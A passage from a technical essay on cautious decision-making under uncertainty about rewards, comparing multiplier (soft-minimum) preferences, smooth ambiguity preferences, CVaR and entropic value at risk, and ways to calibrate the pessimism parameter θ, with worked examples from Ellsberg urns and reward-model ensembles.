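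A weaker version of the objection still holds, because choices between urns can show that an agent treats two sources of uncertainty differently, but not why. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, points out that Ellsberg's subjects may have different attitudes to risk for the two sources, without any doubt about which prior is right. Strzalecki's formula fits this explanation and the one based on doubt about the prior equally well, so people's choices leave their motive open. An agent's designer knows the motive, but has to defend it on grounds other than the formula.

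### Measuring the belief penalty

Strzalecki proposes estimating θ by asking a person what sure sum they value as much as the bet on the known urn, and what sure sum they value as much as the bet on the unknown urn. The first sum depends only on the curvature of utility, because the criterion reduces to expected utility when the odds are known. Once the curvature is known, the second sum gives θ.

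Suppose someone with $100 can win another $100, and utility is some power of total wealth. If this person values the bet on the known urn at $45.71, the power is one half, so utility is the square root of wealth. If the bet on the unknown urn is worth $40, then θ solves

exp(−√140/θ) = ½ exp(−√100/θ) + ½ exp(−√200/θ),

which gives a θ of about 8.9. The unit is the square root of a dollar, so the number means nothing without the utility function.

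Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring ambiguity attitude*, use a simpler method that avoids measuring utility. They look for the person's matching probability, r, the share of winning balls that would make a known urn exactly as attractive as the unknown one. If a win is worth w units of utility and a loss 0, then

r w = −θ log(½ exp(−w/θ) + ½).

The matching probability r depends only on the ratio w/θ. In the example above, where that ratio is 1, r is 0.38. A matching probability of one half means the person does not care about ambiguity, and a lower one means they are averse to it.

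They applied the method to two earlier surveys, of 1,821 people in the Netherlands and 3,217 in the United States. The prize was 15 euros or dollars, which they scaled to 15 units of utility. The median matching probability was 40.6 per cent in the Dutch survey and 47.0 per cent in the American one, corresponding to θ of roughly 20 and 50. The typical respondent was therefore only mildly ambiguity averse.

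Among respondents, 23 per cent of the Dutch and 36 per cent of the Americans preferred the unknown urn, with a matching probability above one half. No multiplier agent can have this preference, because its score for an option never exceeds the mean under the prior. To cover these respondents, Baillon and colleagues drop the uncertainty aversion axiom and work with σ = 1/θ, which they allow to be negative. A negative σ makes φ convex and replaces the adversary with an ally who picks the most favourable belief, again with a penalty for departing from the prior. Leaving out these respondents matters much less for designing a cautious agent than for a theory of how people behave.

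A low measured θ may mean that a person strongly dislikes ambiguity or that they perceive a great deal of it. A designer might want to separate these two explanations, but θ alone cannot distinguish an agent with a poor prior from one that is timid about a good prior.

### Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

None of this shows that an agent should be ambiguity averse, and the macroeconomist Christopher Sims argued in his 2001 paper *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* that it should not be. Sims was criticizing maxmin reasoning in monetary policy. He accepted that such rules may describe how people behave, but saw no reason to recommend that policymakers deliberately violate the sure-thing principle. If an agent applies maxmin afresh to each new set of options, its choices may fit no single prior, and someone can then offer it a series of bets that together are certain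 to lose money (a Dutch book). Sims still thought worst-case calculations were useful for producing priors that a decision maker can inspect and, if they make no sense, reject.

His second complaint was about which uncertainties the adversary could exploit. The monetary models of the time allowed for uncertainty in an equation's exact coefficients but assumed that inflation had no lasting effect on output, or that a central bank could always stop a deflationary spiral. Talk of robustness could then distract from the larger uncertainty about those assumptions. The same can happen with rewards, since the adversary can only reweight hypotheses that someone has included.

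The first complaint applies only in part to multiplier preferences. They satisfy the sure-thing principle across hypotheses but violate it across events with known odds, which is enough for a Dutch book. Suppose a trader offers the agent from the urn example a ticket that will become a bet on red or a bet on black in Urn I, depending on a fair coin toss. The coin makes the odds even, so the agent values the ticket at 5 and pays 4.9 for it. After the toss, the agent holds a bet on one known colour, which it values at only 3.80, and the trader buys it back for 3.9. The agent has lost 1 unit for certain. If it had foreseen the sale, it would have paid to keep the result of the toss hidden until after the draw.

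In *The ambiguity aversion literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticize the whole field for this kind of behaviour. They argue that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to an aversion to information and a sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs, which most economists would consider absurd. The agent can avoid the loss by choosing a complete policy before the toss and keeping to it, which fits the criterion because V_θ ranks complete policies. But after the coin lands on heads, such an agent must refuse to sell for 3.9 a bet that it would value at 3.80 if it were seeing the bet for the first time. It refuses because of what the ticket would have been if the coin had landed on tails, which to a critic looks much like attention to a sunk cost.

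Nehring replies that the difficulty with choices over time does not show that ambiguity aversion is irrational, because one could equally conclude that it is rational and that acting over time under ambiguity is hard. But Nehring agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the literature has not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. Nehring proposes instead that an agent with too little evidence for one prior should keep a set of reasonable priors and rank one option above another only if it ranks higher under every prior in the set. When the ranking depends on the prior, the agent should look for a choice it can defend without arbitrarily favouring one prior.

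Nehring illustrates this with Pascal's wager and many rival gods. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 otherwise. Following one faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god does and −1 if none does. A faith is better than a secular life only if its god has a probability of at least 5 per cent. A probability that high may seem defensible for any single god, but it cannot be right for all of them if there are more than 20 faiths with equally good evidence. Choosing a faith at random is then worse than a secular life whether or not a god exists, and the robust choice is a secular life. If only one faith were available, this argument would not apply, and the person might reasonably choose the faith.

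A choice that changes when unchosen options are removed violates a standard consistency condition. Multiplier preferences satisfy this condition because they score each policy independently of the alternatives. Nehring shows that ambiguity aversion replaces robust choice if one insists on this consistency, and calls ambiguity aversion a "semi-rational" response. The argument leads to maxmin over the reasonable priors, so it supports multiplier preferences only indirectly. Nehring also concedes that the computation needed for ideally robust choice appears daunting.

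## Uncertainty about the reward and chance within a reward

A return v_i(π) is an average over everything that happens by chance when hypothesis R_i is true. The multiplier criterion takes this average before applying the exponential, as do Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2020) in *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization*. Others apply the exponential earlier, which can change the score even if the hypotheses, the prior and θ stay the same. Hahami and colleagues apply it to one response of a language model at a time, and Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, apply it to uncertainty and chance together. Russel, Hau and their coauthors study uncertainty about how an environment behaves, not about its reward, but they face the same choice of when to apply the exponential.

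Let y be one complete outcome, such as a language model's response or a robot's whole trajectory. Let π(y) be the probability that policy π leads to y, and r_i(y) the total reward of y under R_i. Then v_i(π) = Σ_y π(y) r_i(y).

### Three places for the exponential

The per-hypothesis value is the multiplier criterion written out in full:

−θ log Σ_i p_i exp(−Σ_y π(y) r_i(y) / θ).

Here the adversary picks one alternative belief for the whole policy, before chance selects an outcome.

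The per-response value is

Σ_y π(y) [ −θ log Σ_i p_i exp(−r_i(y)/θ) ].

Here the adversary picks its belief after seeing the outcome, so it can pick a different belief for each outcome. The term in square brackets is the effective reward, which can replace an ordinary reward score when training a language model.

The joint value is

−θ log Σ_i Σ_y p_i π(y) exp(−r_i(y)/θ).

Here the adversary can change the probability of every pair of hypothesis and outcome, and so the probabilities of the outcomes themselves. If a policy always leads to the same outcome, the three values are equal.

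All three come from one minimization with different limits on the adversary. Let P(i, y) = p_i π(y) be the reference probability of a pair. The adversary replaces P with Q and incurs a penalty of θ KL(Q||P). Hansen and Miao, in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, split a divergence of this kind into two parts:

KL(Q||P) = Σ_i q_i log(q_i/p_i) + Σ_i q_i Σ_y Q(y|i) log(Q(y|i)/π(y)).

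The first sum measures the change in belief about the hypotheses, and the second measures the change in the probabilities of the outcomes under each hypothesis. For the joint value, the adversary may change both. For the per-hypothesis value, the outcome probabilities under each hypothesis must stay at π(y), so the second sum is zero. For the per-response value, each outcome must keep its overall probability π(y), but the adversary may pair it with the hypotheses that rate it lowest.

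### The order of the three values

At the same θ, the joint value is at most the per-response value, which is at most the per-hypothesis value, which is at most the mean. The last inequality holds because the adversary can always keep the prior. The other two follow from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, with the direction reversed for a concave function.

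Let S(x) = −θ log Σ p_i exp(−x_i/θ) be the soft minimum of a list of rewards x. For any fixed belief, the expected reward plus the penalty is linear in x plus a constant. S is the minimum of these functions over all beliefs, so it is concave. The per-response value is the average of S over outcomes, and the per-hypothesis value is S at the average rewards. By concavity, the per-response value is at most the per-hypothesis value.

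Let z(y) = Σ p_i exp(−r_i(y)/θ). The joint value is −θ log of the average of z(y), and the per-response value is the average of −θ log z(y). Since −log is convex, the joint value is at most the per-response value.

Three examples show how much the values can differ. In "opposed responses", θ is 1 and a policy chooses between two responses with equal probability. One of two equally likely hypotheses scores them +1 and −1, and the other reverses the scores. In "agreed gamble", θ is also 1, and the policy yields 0 or 2 with equal probability under every hypothesis. In the last column, θ is 10 and an agent follows one of the earlier policies, Bold 14 per cent of the time and Hedge otherwise. Each policy is assumed to lead to one fixed trajectory.

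| Value | Opposed responses | Agreed gamble | Bold and Hedge mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | −0.43 | 0.57 | 5.78 |
| Per-response | −0.43 | 1 | 5.85 |
| Per-hypothesis | 0 | 1 | 6.38 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 6.60 |

With opposed responses, the policy's expected return is 0 under both hypotheses, so a single change of belief cannot lower it. But each response alone is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its soft minimum is −log(½ exp(−1) + ½ exp(1)) = −0.43. The agreed gamble involves no uncertainty about the reward, so only the joint value falls below the mean, to −log(½ + ½ exp(−2)) = 0.57.

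### Hedging by mixing responses

Choosing between opposed responses with equal probability is a hedge, like tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on in Ellsberg's unknown urn. Hansen and Sargent give a similar example in which two options swap lotteries when an unknown parameter changes, so an even mixture of the two removes all exposure to the parameter.

Only the per-hypothesis value can be higher for such a mixture than for the best single response. Hedge alone scores 6.33 on all three measures. Mixing in some of Bold raises the per-hypothesis value to 6.38 but lowers the other two below 6. The per-response value is a weighted average of the scores of individual responses, so no mixture can beat the best single response. The same is true of the joint value, which is highest when the average of z(y) is lowest, and putting all the probability on the response with the smallest z(y)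 minimises that average.

The difference grows as a policy spreads over more responses. Suppose it chooses evenly among n responses, each independently worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. At θ = 1 the per-hypothesis value is

−n log(½ exp(−1/n) + ½ exp(1/n)),

which is −0.43 for one response, −0.24 for two and −0.05 for ten. The per-response value remains −0.43. If instead one hypothesis scores all the responses +1 and the other scores them all −1, mixing does not help, and both values are −0.43 for any n. The per-hypothesis value therefore distinguishes errors that cancel from errors that all responses share.

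To make this distinction, a designer needs to know how each hypothesis scores many different responses. An ensemble of reward models provides these scores if the designer records which model gave each one. Hahami and colleagues instead specify a separate distribution of rewards for each prompt and response, which does not show whether errors on different responses are correlated. The same applies across prompts, so the two values may differ greatly for a language model that answers thousands of prompts.

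For the opposed responses, the per-response adversary assigns probability 0.88 to whichever hypothesis gives the chosen response −1. It therefore favours a different hypothesis after each response, as if it could change the reward after seeing what the agent did, even though a single reward function is supposed to be true throughout.

One reason to still use the per-response value is that it protects the agent against the trader who sold it a coin-toss ticket and bought it back for less. The agent would have valued the ticket at 3.80 all along, so the trader could not have profited. But the agent would then undervalue a ticket that wins half the time whatever the urn contains.

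Another reason is that the cancellation may not be real. If an ensemble has only five reward models, optimization may find a mixture of responses on which their errors cancel, even though a sixth model would have scored the mixture differently. The per-response value ignores such cancellation. It is a lower bound on the per-hypothesis value at the same θ, so a policy that scores well on it scores at least as well on the per-hypothesis value.

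### Penalizing ordinary chance

The joint value depends only on the overall distribution of rewards, which combines uncertainty about the reward with chance within it. At θ = 1, a toss of a coin known to be fair, paying +1 or −1, has a joint value of −0.43. A response has the same value if its reward is +1 under one hypothesis and −1 under another, and the two are equally likely. An agent with joint values would therefore value bets on Ellsberg's two urns equally, as the merely risk-averse agent does.

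The exponential can also be used when the agent has a single known reward. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (Nass, Belousov and Peters, 2019) applies it to the agent's random returns in tasks that include robot badminton. The agent learns by trying randomly chosen settings, which adds to the variation in its returns. In a simple test problem, cautious updates always narrowed the range of settings the agent tried, which may stop learning too early. The joint value would have the same drawback, because it counts the agent's own exploration as risk.

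Caution about chance can also fail to protect against uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Russel and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated cart balancing a pole. The cart's motion involves no chance, but the agent does not know exactly how the cart behaves. A method averse only to chance left the returns as variable as ordinary learning did. A method that applied the exponential across models cut the variance of the returns by more than half and kept the average return close to that of ordinary learning. This was one small simulation, but its result agrees with the formulas.

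Hau and colleagues argue for combining the two kinds of caution. They question being averse to doubt about the model but neutral to chance, and they show that the combined problem is easier to solve. The soft minimum has what they call the tower property, which means it can be computed first over chance under each hypothesis and then over the hypotheses. This lets them plan backwards one step at a time, and some policy without random choices is always optimal. Many criteria that are averse only to doubt about the model require random choices, for the same reason that mixing Bold with Hedge raised the per-hypothesis value.

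However, their planning method assumes that the environment draws a new model independently at every step, whereas an agent with reward hypotheses faces one unknown reward that stays the same. Suppose one hypothesis gives +1 at each of two steps and another, equally likely, gives −1 at each. The total is 2 or −2, and its soft minimum at θ = 1 is −1.33. If the reward were redrawn at each step, the value would be −0.87. Now suppose one hypothesis gives +1 and then −1, and the other gives −1 and then +1. The total is always 0, but redrawing the reward still gives −0.87. Treating a fixed reward as if it were redrawn at every step can therefore make an agent too bold, as in the first example, or too cautious, as in the second.

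### Distorting the prior or the prediction

Hansen and Miao compare two robustness problems that correspond to the per-hypothesis and joint values. In both, a decision maker has a prior over an unknown parameter, and each parameter value determines the probabilities of the outcomes. Averaging these probabilities over the prior gives the predictive distribution.

The joint value comes from the problem in which the adversary may change both the prior and the odds, with a single penalty for the total divergence. The solution shifts the predictive distribution towards outcomes with low utility, but does not change what the decision maker would believe about the parameter after seeing an outcome. The per-hypothesis value comes from the problem in which the adversary can change only the prior. The solution shifts the prior towards parameter values with low expected utility.

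Their setting differs from reward uncertainty because their parameter affects how likely an outcome is but not how good it is. The two match if we treat the amount of reward as the outcome, so that each reward hypothesis gives a probability for each possible amount. The per-response value has no counterpart in their two problems. Once the amount of reward is known, further changing beliefs about the hypotheses cannot lower that amount.

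The two problems also behave differently over short periods. Suppose reward builds up at an average rate of either +1 or −1 per hour, with equal probability, and normally distributed chance adds a variance of 1 per hour. At θ = 1, the joint value for one hour is the mean minus 0.43 for doubt about the rate and 0.50 for chance. For a hundredth of an hour, these deductions are 0.00005 and 0.005. The deduction for chance shrinks in proportion to the length of the period, while the deduction for doubt shrinks with the square of the length. If the agent computed a new joint value for each short period, its caution would therefore come almost entirely from chance.

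Hansen and Miao propose reducing the penalty on changes to the prior in proportion to the length of the period. With θ = 0.01 for each hundredth of an hour, the deductions for doubt again add up to 0.43 per hour. But if the joint value used the same θ, the deductions for chance would add up to 50 per hour. So a single θ cannot give sensible deductions for both doubt and chance at every time scale.

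### Smooth ambiguity preferences

The per-hypothesis value also has an interpretation without an adversary. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, describe a person who considers several probability models and judges an option by

Σ_i p_i φ(expected utility under model i).

The weights p_i represent the person's beliefs about the models, the utility function represents their attitude to known risks, and φ represents their attitude to ambiguity. If φ is concave, the person dislikes variation in expected utility across models. Economists call preferences of this form smooth ambiguity preferences. They rank policies exactly as the per-hypothesis value does when the models are reward hypotheses, the expected utilities are expected returns, and φ(v) = −exp(−v/θ).

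In the April 2003 working version, they prove that φ must again be linear or exponential if adding the same amount to every utility never changes the person's choices. They also show that the criterion approaches maxmin over the models as ambiguity aversion grows without bound.

Their theory relies on preferences between bets about which model is correct, and they acknowledge the possible objection that no one may be able to verify the answer. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the same formula from choices between options that assign a lottery with known odds to each state of the world. They study the case where the person believes that data could reveal the true model. Reward hypotheses do not always meet this condition, as in the lava example.

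Separating risk aversion from ambiguity aversion matters because they can have opposite effects. In an example from Klibanoff and colleagues, an investor divides a dollar between two assets. Asset one returns $3 or $1 per dollar, with known even odds. Asset two returns $2 or $1, and the chance of $2 is either ¼ or ¾, with equal probability. An investor with moderate risk aversion and no ambiguity aversion puts 48 per cent in asset one. Raising risk aversion tenfold lowers this share to 34 per cent, because the investor spreads the money more widely to reduce risk. Adding strong ambiguity aversion to moderate risk aversion instead raises the share to 64 per cent, because the investor moves money away from the asset with unknown odds.

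### Doubt about the reward alone

The per-hypothesis value is the only one of the three that represents just doubt about a single fixed reward function. Javed and colleagues use this form when they apply the soft minimum to a policy's expected returns. The per-response value also leaves out agreed chance, but it allows the true reward to differ from one response to the next. The joint value adds doubt about the odds of outcomes.

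A designer who wants caution about both can keep them separate. Hansen and Sargent see little reason to cover doubt about the prior and doubt about the models with a single divergence, and they give each its own penalty. For rewards, one can first compute, for each hypothesis,

w_i = −η log Σ_y π(y) exp(−r_i(y)/η),

and then score the policy by −θ log Σ p_i exp(−w_i/θ). Setting η equal to θ gives the joint value. As η grows without limit, w_i approaches the ordinary return v_i and the score approaches the per-hypothesis value.

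For a robot, a finite η could represent doubt about how often its wheels slip. A language model computes the probabilities behind its random choices itself, so there is no similar doubt about their odds. The designer could still choose a finite η because they dislike variable results, but a reward that correctly measures how good each result is already accounts for that dislike.

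## Setting the degree of pessimism

Once a designer has listed the hypotheses and settled on a prior, the belief penalty θ alone determines how cautious a multiplier agent is. θ can take any value from zero to infinity, and its unit, reward per nat, gives little sense of what value is reasonable. In *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem with the soft minimum in planning under chance. They note that it is easy to optimize, but that practitioners prefer other risk measures because those are easier to interpret.

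### From the mean to the minimum

As θ grows, the score tends to the mean. As θ approaches zero, the adversary puts nearly all the probability on the hypothesis with the lowest return among those with a positive prior, and the score tends to that return.

| θ | Bold | Hedge | Idle | Nats spent against Bold | Nats spent against Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 7.80 | 6.40 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
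| 100 | 7.57 | 6.39 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.00006 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 6.33 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.008 |
| 1 | −17.00 | 4.81 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.1 | −19.70 | 2.30 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Limit at 0 | −20 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The last two columns also give the rate at which each score changes with θ. A small increase in θ raises the score by that increase times the number of nats, because the adversary's belief is already optimal and adjusting it has no first-order effect. A score therefore never falls as θ rises.

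The agent picks Bold when θ is above about 22, Hedge between about 0.33 and 22, and Idle below that. Hedge is best over such a wide range that a designer choosing among these three policies would not need to set θ precisely. Marthe and colleagues prove that a similar pattern holds for planning problems with finitely many states, actions and steps. The best policy stays the same over intervals of the parameter, and only finitely many policies are ever best. They compute all of these policies, which they call the optimality front, so that a designer can compare them on a measure that is easier to understand, such as the probability that the return falls below a given level. Their result applies when the reward function is known and only the outcomes are random. When the reward function is uncertain and the agent can mix policies, the best choice may instead shift gradually. For example, the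 best mixture of Bold and Hedge is 14 per cent Bold at θ = 10 and 31 per cent Bold at θ = 15.

For large θ, a series shows which features of the returns matter:

V_θ = mean − variance/(2θ) + κ₃/(6θ²) − …

Here κ₃ is the third cumulant, the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the low returns lie further from the mean than the high ones. Bold has a variance of 41.6 and a κ₃ of −1,068. At θ = 100, the first two terms give 7.59, and adding the third gives the correct score, 7.57. At θ = 10, two terms give the mean-variance score of 5.72 and three give 3.94, still well above the true score of 2.91. Below about θ = 6.8, the series for Bold does not converge.

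If the returns follow a Gaussian distribution, the two-term formula is exact because every term after the variance is zero. For other distributions, dropping the later terms can cause large errors when θ is small. Below about θ = 0.75, the formula scores Bold under −20, which no belief about the three hypotheses could justify. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure in an illustration with ten reward models, two of which give a low score to a response that the other eight score highly. They nevertheless recommend the two-term formula as a default for ensembles of three to ten models, because the higher terms can't be estimated well from so few scores. Even the variance has a relative error of about 71 per cent when it is estimated from five models. The full soft minimum of a small sample is biased upward, and a single low score can dominate it when θ is small.

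### The price of an improbable hypothesis

A simple bound shows how much an improbable hypothesis can matter. The adversary can always choose certainty of hypothesis i, which uses log(1/p_i) nats, so

V_θ(π) ≤ v_i(π) + θ log(1/p_i) for every i.

There is a near-converse. With N hypotheses, the sum in the closed form is at most N times its largest term, and taking logarithms gives

V_θ(π) ≥ min over i of [ v_i(π) + θ log(1/p_i) ] − θ log N.

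So the score is close to the worst case found after adding an amount to each hypothesis's value, with more added for less probable hypotheses. For Bold at θ = 1, the bounds are −17.00 and −18.10, and the score is −17.00. At θ = 10, the bounds are much looser, at 9.96 and −1.03.

The allowance grows by 2.3θ for each factor of ten in improbability, and reaches 13.8θ at one in a million. Let d be the gap between the score that the other hypotheses would give and the return under the improbable one. Adding a hypothesis with probability p lowers the score by

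θ log(1 − p + p exp(d/θ)).

When a hypothesis has a probability of one in a million, a gap of 10θ lowers the score by only 0.02θ. A gap of 13.8θ lowers it by 0.69θ, and a gap of 20θ lowers it by 6.2θ. Beyond 20θ, the score falls almost one for one with the return under that hypothesis.

The agent can therefore ignore hypotheses that are both unlikely and only moderately bad, but remote disasters affect its evaluation far more than they affect the mean. The same gap of 20θ would lower the mean by only 0.00002θ. The objection that expected value gives too much weight to tiny probabilities of enormous losses thus applies more strongly to the multiplier criterion.

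Remote disasters dominate the score unless hypotheses lose probability quickly enough as they get worse. Suppose a designer lists ever stranger hypotheses, each a tenth as probable as the one before and 3θ worse. Their effect on the mean soon becomes negligible. But each new term in the exponential sum is the last one multiplied by exp(3)/10, or about 2, so every addition eventually lowers the score by about another 0.69θ. If each hypothesis were only 2θ worse than the one before, the terms would shrink and the score would settle. A designer can easily describe a hypothesis under which some harmless act is worth −1000θ, but nobody can credibly estimate whether that hypothesis has a probability above or below exp(−1000).

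Bounding the returns removes this danger. If they all lie within a range B, a hypothesis with a prior far below exp(−B/θ) has almost no effect. In the example, the range is 30, so at θ = 10 this threshold is about 0.05, which is C's prior. However, the agent can no longer represent losses beyond the bound, even where they are real.

### Heavy tails

A continuous distribution of returns raises the same issue in a sharper form. The Laplace distribution has a peak at its mean m and falls off exponentially on both sides, with density proportional to exp(−|v − m|/b). Its soft minimum is

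V_θ = m + θ log(1 − b²/θ²) when θ > b,

and minus infinity when θ is equal to b or smaller. At θ = 2b, the score is 0.58b below the mean, and at θ = 1.1b it is 1.93b below. The adversary gains b nats' worth of trouble more cheaply than it pays for it once θ reaches b, because moving probability further into the tail then lowers the expected return faster than it raises the penalty. The two-term formula gives no warning of this, since at θ = b it subtracts only b.

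The score is finite at every positive θ when the return is Gaussian, but minus infinity at every finite θ when the distribution's lower tail shrinks only as a power of the return, as in Student's t.

A finite sample hides the problem because its soft minimum can never be lower than its lowest member. If a designer draws returns from a Laplace distribution with scale b and sets θ = b/2, each tenfold increase in the sample typically lowers the estimate by about 1.15b, without limit. The problem would not be visible in an ensemble of five reward models. Before trusting a low θ, it is therefore useful to check whether the score keeps falling as the ensemble grows.

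### A fixed budget for the adversary

Under constraint preferences, the version with a size limit, a policy's score for a budget of ρ nats is

W_ρ(π) = min of Σ q_i v_i(π) over all q with KL(q||p) ≤ ρ.

Hansen and colleagues link the two versions by a pair of formulas known as a Legendre transform. For a single policy, one of them reads

W_ρ(π) = max over θ ≥ 0 of [ V_θ(π) − θρ ].

The θ that solves this is the penalty per nat at which the adversary would choose a KL divergence of exactly ρ nats, and it differs from policy to policy. At θ = 10, the adversary chooses a divergence of 0.82 nats against Bold. If it is allowed 0.82 nats against each policy, Bold scores −5.25 and Hedge scores 4.30, but the θ at which it would choose 0.82 nats against Hedge is about 1.6. A single θ therefore does not correspond to a single set of beliefs that the agent takes seriously.

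In their slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016), Hansen and Sargent treat this as a drawback of θ. They describe the constraint version as the one they really care about, because its budget has a statistical meaning and is natural to hold fixed when comparing plans. They use the multiplier version as an intermediate step because it is easier to solve. They fix θ, solve the problem, compute how many nats the adversary used, and try another θ if that number doesn't match the budget.

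Finance uses the same rule in the entropic value at risk, which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012. This measure is a worst case over a KL ball whose radius depends on a confidence level α. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) gives the radius as −log α. At α = 1, the measure equals the mean. *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"* (Delbaen, 2015) notes that it tends to the lowest possible outcome as α goes to zero.

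In the running example, the constraint agent picks Bold for budgets below about 0.026 nats, Hedge up to about 1.8 nats, and Idle above that. These boundaries correspond to confidence levels of 0.97 and 0.16, so even a level that sounds moderate, such as 0.1, leads to Idle.

### Capping each probability

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst share α of the prior probability. Javed and colleagues use it as the main measure of risk in their work on reward hypotheses, and their agent maximizes a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. CVaR is also a worst case over beliefs, in which the adversary may scale up any probability by a factor of at most 1/α. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) gives the general form, which for reward hypotheses becomes q_i ≤ p_i/α.

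A belief within this cap has a divergence of at most log(1/α), so it also lies in the KL ball for the same α. The entropic value at risk is therefore never higher than CVaR at that level. The difference matters here. At a level of 0.1, CVaR gives Hedge a score of 4 and ranks it above Idle, and Hedge remains the choice under CVaR at every level between about 0.07 and 0.53.

The rules differ most in how they treat unlikely disasters. In the next table, C has a prior probability of one in a million, the prior probabilities of A and B stay in the same ratio, and Bold's return under C gets steadily worse.

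| Score for Bold | C returns −20 | C returns −200 | C returns −2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.26 | 9.26 | 9.26 |
| CVaR, level 0.1 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| KL ball, 0.82 nats | 6.8 | −7.3 | −150 |
| Multiplier, θ = 10 | 9.22 | −62 | −1,862 |
| Hard worst case | −20 | −200 | −2,000 |

With the KL ball, the adversary can raise the probability of C from one in a million to about 0.08, and it does so even when C is only moderately bad. Under multiplier preferences, C has no visible effect at −20 but almost completely determines the result at −2,000. Under CVaR, the probability of C can grow only tenfold, so C has little effect in any column.

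CVaR is thus the only one of the three cautious rules that effectively limits the influence of remote disasters. It does this by assuming that the prior is never wrong by more than a factor of 1/α, which is a strong assumption about a probability of one in a million. CVaR also ignores improvements outside the tail. At a level of 0.1, for example, raising Bold's return under A would not change Bold's score. As Javed and colleagues point out, CVaR, unlike the soft minimum, is not differentiable everywhere, which makes it less convenient for training a policy step by step.

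For Laplace-distributed returns with scale b, both alternatives stay finite. At a level of 0.1, CVaR is 2.6b below the mean and the entropic value at risk is 4.2b below it. For returns that follow a Student's t distribution, the entropic value at risk is minus infinity at every level below 1, while CVaR is finite as long as the mean is finite. Hahami and colleagues therefore suggest CVaR for reward distributions with heavy tails.

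Both alternatives lack one advantage of the soft minimum. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), the soft minimum is the only relevant measure besides the mean that depends only on the distribution of outcomes and has the tower property. This is a reason to keep it if the designer also wants caution about chance and wants to plan backwards step by step.

### Detection errors

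A designer could estimate θ from people's choices between urns, or set it equal to the coefficient that keeps a language model close to its reference policy, as Hahami and colleagues do. Neither value depends on how wrong the prior might be, but economists have a method that accounts for this, at least for models of the world.

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, start from the fact that a decision maker has limited data, so the adversary should be able to use only the models that the data could not easily rule out. One picks a θ, computes the worst-case model, and imagines a statistician who sees a record of length T from either that model or the reference model. The statistician picks whichever model makes the record more likely. The detection-error probability is the average of the two error rates, one for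 each model that might have produced the record. A probability of one half means the record is useless for telling the models apart, while a probability near zero means the agent is guarding against a model that the data would already have ruled out. One then adjusts θ until the probability reaches a chosen target.

If the worst case shifts the average of a normally distributed shock by w standard deviations per period, the detection-error probability is

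Φ(−|w|√T / 2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture, applies the formula to 235 quarters of American consumption data. A target of 10 per cent allows a shift of 0.167 standard deviations, or 0.014 nats per quarter.

The corresponding θ depends heavily on the reference model. It is about 6.0 if shocks to consumption are permanent, and about 1.2 if consumption gradually returns to a trend. Using 6.0 in the model with a trend would raise the detection-error probability to about 40 per cent, so the agent would be guarding against much smaller errors in the model. QuantEcon therefore recommends fixing the detection-error probability or the divergence across models and letting θ vary.

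Hansen and Sargent (2019), in *Macroeconomic Uncertainty Prices when Beliefs are Tenuous*, do this in a model of economic growth. They reset θ to reach chosen amounts of divergence, then estimate how much more data would halve the chance of confusing the worst case with the model it distorts. In their four settings, this takes between 142 and 668 quarters. That is at least 35 years, so an investor would find the worst case hard to dismiss. Choosing the target still takes judgement, but a 10 per cent chance of error means the same thing in every problem, unlike a θ of 10.

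### Records for a prior over rewards

The single unknown reward function is drawn from the prior only once, so the most we could learn from any record is which hypothesis was true. The best test between the prior and the tilted belief picks whichever gave that hypothesis the higher probability, and its average error rate is ½ Σ min(p_i, q_i). At θ = 10 this is 28 per cent for Bold and 48 per cent for Hedge.

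A target of 10 per cent would then permit a θ of about 6.2 against Bold, at which the adversary raises C from 0.05 to 0.85. That target is far too permissive to be a useful check. The closest economic case is Hansen and Sargent's *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011), which calibrates doubt about a prior over hidden states or parameters, but its decision maker confronts that uncertainty repeatedly.

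A designer can get repeated observations by looking across tasks. Suppose the agent has worked on many similar tasks, each with its own hidden reward function, and people later established which kind of hypothesis held in each. With 20 such tasks, a statistician who counts how often C held could not distinguish a frequency of 0.05 from one of 0.23 with an average error rate below 10 per cent. With 50 tasks, the upper figure drops to about 0.155. When the agent evaluates Bold, a θ of about 17 raises the worst-case probability of C to 0.23, and a θ of about 23 raises it to 0.155. The agent would therefore choose Hedge if θ were set from 20 tasks and Bold if it were set from 50.

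Even then, the constraint version can favor a different policy. At θ = 23.4, the multiplier version favors Bold, which scores 6.50 to Hedge's 6.37, and the adversary uses 0.077 nats against Bold. If the adversary can use up to 0.077 nats against every policy, Hedge wins, 5.88 to 4.69. The multiplier score adds the penalty back to the expected return, which helps Bold more because the adversary uses more nats against it. A designer who calibrates θ to a record should also check the choice under the matching constraint, and treat a disagreement as a sign that the record does not settle which policy to choose.

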